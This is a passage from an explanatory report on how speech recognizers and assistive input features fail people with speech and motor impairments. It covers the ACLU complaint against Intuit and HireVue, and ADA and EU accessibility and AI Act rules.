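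Apple's Vocal Shortcuts lets users choose a phrase to trigger an action. Apple says the device learns the user's speech patterns without sending them to the company. Like other systems that match stored phrases, Vocal Shortcuts suits commands but not dictation.

In 2022, Apple introduced Siri Pause Time, which lets users lengthen how long Siri waits through silence before it responds. Allowing longer pauses removed most cutoffs in tests by Lea and colleagues. A news report on the feature, *Apple Debuts Siri Pause Time, iPhone Live Captions* (2022), also mentions Voiceitt, a startup that had an iOS app for people with impaired speech and a partnership with Amazon that let these users control Alexa.

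AbilityNet's *Breaking barriers* describes Apple's Eye Tracking, which lets people with motor impairments control an iPhone or iPad by looking at it. This replaces touch gestures rather than recognizing them more accurately, so it could greatly help someone who can't draw on a screen, but not someone whose drawn gestures the recognizer misreads.

### What errors cost

The mildest consequence for users is having to repeat a command. At the cutoff rates of Apple's standard endpointer, people with moderate or severe stuttering would need about 131 attempts to complete 100 commands, compared with 103 for the general population, assuming repeat attempts are as likely to be cut off as first attempts.

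Some people give up, and many people who stutter don't use voice-based AI tools at all. Errors may not always be the reason, but when they drive people away, the error rate in a company's own data falls. Suppose an assistant fails on 40% of commands from 60 users and on 10% from another 40, for an average of 28%. If half of the first group quits, the average falls to about 23%, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone.

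A spoken phone menu is harder to abandon when it is the only way to reach a bank or a clinic. Callers also can't see what the recognizer heard. If a menu requires three answers and recognizes each correctly 70% of the time, about a third of calls get through without an error.

Some banks identify callers by voice. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that voice authentication becomes less accurate as a voice changes with age or health, which can lock people out of their accounts. People with ALS, whose speech can change within weeks, seem to be at particular risk.

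Errors can also end up in records that other people rely on. Whisper's transcripts, for example, have included invented health conditions. Lin and colleagues note that errors in medical dictation include wrong drug names and doses, though the dictation evidence they cite concerns accented speech rather than speech disorders. A patient or job applicant may never see the transcript, and so may have no chance to correct it as they could their own text message.

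### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The most detailed public account of such a case comes from a woman identified as D.K., who worked for the financial software company Intuit. On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint on her behalf with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. The complaint is against Intuit and HireVue, which sells video interview software.

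D.K. is Pawnee and Deaf, and she speaks English with a deaf accent. A deaf accent is different from dysarthria but causes similar problems for speech recognizers. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a study in which several recognizers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

The complaint makes these allegations about her application for promotion in 2024:

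- D.K. asked for a human captioner for the video interview. Intuit told her that HireVue's software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on automatic captions from her browser.
- HireVue's software probably transcribed her answers badly and scored the transcripts.
- After Intuit rejected her, she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

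In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. called that remark "deeply offensive".

Both companies deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint rests on a mistaken assumption and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, the allegation about automatic scoring fails. The complaint's evidence for it is indirect: HireVue sells such a tool, recognizers do poorly on deaf speech, and the feedback email looked automated to D.K. The cited research didn't test HireVue's recognizer on her answers. But the allegation about captions doesn't depend on AI. If Intuit withheld captions that D.K. needed to understand the questions, it could have broken the law even if a person judged every answer.

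The complaint also alleges an earlier episode that bears more directly on speech recognition. In D.K.'s first year, Intuit used software to measure how closely its tax advisers followed their scripts on calls. The software marked her as departing from the script, and she concluded from a meeting with her manager that it was misrecognizing her words. According to the complaint, her supervisors said they couldn't correct the measure, and Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat even though customers had rated her well. Intuit's denial covers this allegation too.

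No finding for either side appears to have become public. Public Justice, D.K.'s co-counsel, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. In *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* (2026), Bussing wrote that outsiders can see little of a case before an administrative agency, and predicted a settlement. Bussing also called the interview transcripts "a mess", which the companies dispute, among other things.

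In October 2026, the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation, mainly over a test of "emotional intelligence" that resembles diagnostic tests for autism. The ACLU (2026) also argues that AI video interviews like those Criteria sells can work less well for disabled applicants.

### What US law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants and employees unless doing so would cause undue hardship. For example, an employer could provide a human captioner or replace a recorded interview with one conducted by a person. The ADA also restricts tests that screen out disabled people. If an applicant has impaired speaking or manual skills, a test must measure the abilities the job needs rather than the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure those skills.

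An employer would find it hard to defend using a badly transcribed interview to assess an applicant for an accounting job under that rule. For a phone job, the employer could argue that clear speech is part of the work, but the transcript would still show how well a recognizer understood the applicant, not how well customers would.

Accommodation usually depends on the applicant asking for it. The email inviting D.K. to the interview gave an address for technical support but none for accommodations, according to the complaint. She knew whom to ask because she already worked at Intuit, but she feared that asking to skip the video interview would hurt her chances. An outside applicant with dysarthria might not know that software would transcribe the answers.

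Federal enforcement has weakened. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI and the ADA from its website, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the agency would also close nearly all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination by the end of September 2025. Workers could still sue, but only within 90 days of receiving a letter from the agency.

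The EEOC's directive to close pending charges that allege only disparate impact matters here because a recognizer's bias is usually unintentional. Charges that also allege intentional discrimination can continue, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. D.K.'s complaint alleges that Intuit knowingly ignored accessibility problems and failed to accommodate her, so it doesn't rest on unintentional effects alone. The EEOC also still brings disability cases and filed 34 under the ADA in fiscal 2025, many for workers with impaired hearing or vision, according to Seyfarth Shaw.

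The law hasn't changed, but courts are extending it to vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, a federal judge has let claims proceed on the theory that the vendor acts as the employers' agent. In June 2026, the judge also allowed one applicant's ADA claim, which concerns gaps in employment rather than speech. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes these rulings, none of which decides whether Workday discriminated.

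State laws mostly require notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Colorado passed a law that would have required annual impact assessments, but replaced it with one centered on notice and disclosure, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. With notice, an applicant with a speech impairment would at least know that an employer uses AI and could ask about it.

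### What EU law requires

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), has applied since June 2025 to consumer products and services such as smartphones, computers, online shops and banking. It includes criteria for use "without vocal capability" and "with limited manipulation or strength". Where its more specific rules don't cover a function, a product that needs voice input must also offer a way to operate it without the voice, and a product that needs manual actions must offer an alternative that doesn't depend on fine manipulation or hand strength.

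A smart speaker with an equivalent phone app could meet the voice criterion even if it misrecognized every command from a person with dysarthria. Companies also assess their own compliance without outside certification, according to Wikipedia's article *European Accessibility Act*.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used to select job applicants or monitor employees' performance. An automated interview or a tool like Intuit's script monitor would probably count, but an ordinary dictation app or gesture control generally would not. The European Disability Forum's *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022) objected that the draft had no mandatory accessibility requirements. Article 16(l) of the final law requires accessibility, but only for high-risk systems.

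That article requires high-risk systems to comply with the European Accessibility Act and the EU's directive on public-sector websites and apps, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*. Those laws are mainly about offering another way to use a product, and the article adds no standard of its own for how accurately a recognizer must transcribe impaired speech.

These duties also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

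### Error rates by disability

None of these laws clearly requires a company to publish error rates by disability. The AI Act comes closest. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers, such as employers, how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for the specific groups it is intended to be used on. A regulator could read this as covering job applicants with speech impairments, but a provider could reply that it designed the system for applicants in general.

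The Omnibus makes such measurement easier by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Companies can therefore no longer use the sensitive status of disability data under EU privacy law as an excuse for not testing, but the Omnibus doesn't require them to recruit people with dysarthria for tests.

New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools and publish a summary, but the audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, not disability. They also compare applicants' scores or selection rates, so they wouldn't reveal whether a low score came from a poor answer or from an error in transcribing it.

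Lawsuits could bring some error rates to light, but years too late to help someone choosing a dictation app. In the Workday case, a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that bias tests prepared at the direction of lawyers may be confidential, but the underlying data on how the tools perform is not. When California agencies investigate a complaint, they may consider whether the company looked for bias, which gives companies a reason to test.

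### An alternative input or equal accuracy

There is a good case for the European approach of requiring another way to operate a device. It can help people now, when even personalized recognizers get many words wrong for some speakers with severe dysarthria. It is also the only approach that helps people who can't speak at all.

An alternative to speech input has to be usable by the same person, and for many people with cerebral palsy or ALS a touchscreen is no easier than a microphone. The alternative may also be slow. Suppose someone speaks 40 words a minute and types five with their eyes. A 40-word message takes eight minutes to type. If a recognizer gets 20% of the words wrong, dictating the message and retyping the eight wrong words takes about 2.6 minutes. Better accuracy would save this person time every day, even if eye typing works well on the same device.

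An alternative input helps only when the user controls the device. Employers choose the software that scores interviews and monitors calls, and the person speaking can't switch it to a keyboard. After D.K. was moved to text chat, the flawed measure no longer applied to her, but she also lost work that she said she did well. An employer that uses a recognizer to judge people should have a person review the recording, or disregard the score unless tests show that the recognizer works for speakers like the person being judged.

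A law requiring equal accuracy would go too far. No current recognizer could meet that standard for severe dysarthria, and a company could comply by dropping voice features or by making recognition worse for everyone else. Requiring companies to offer an alternative input method and publish error rates by severity of impairment seems more workable. A person with moderate dysarthria could then judge beforehand whether an app was worth two hours of recording.
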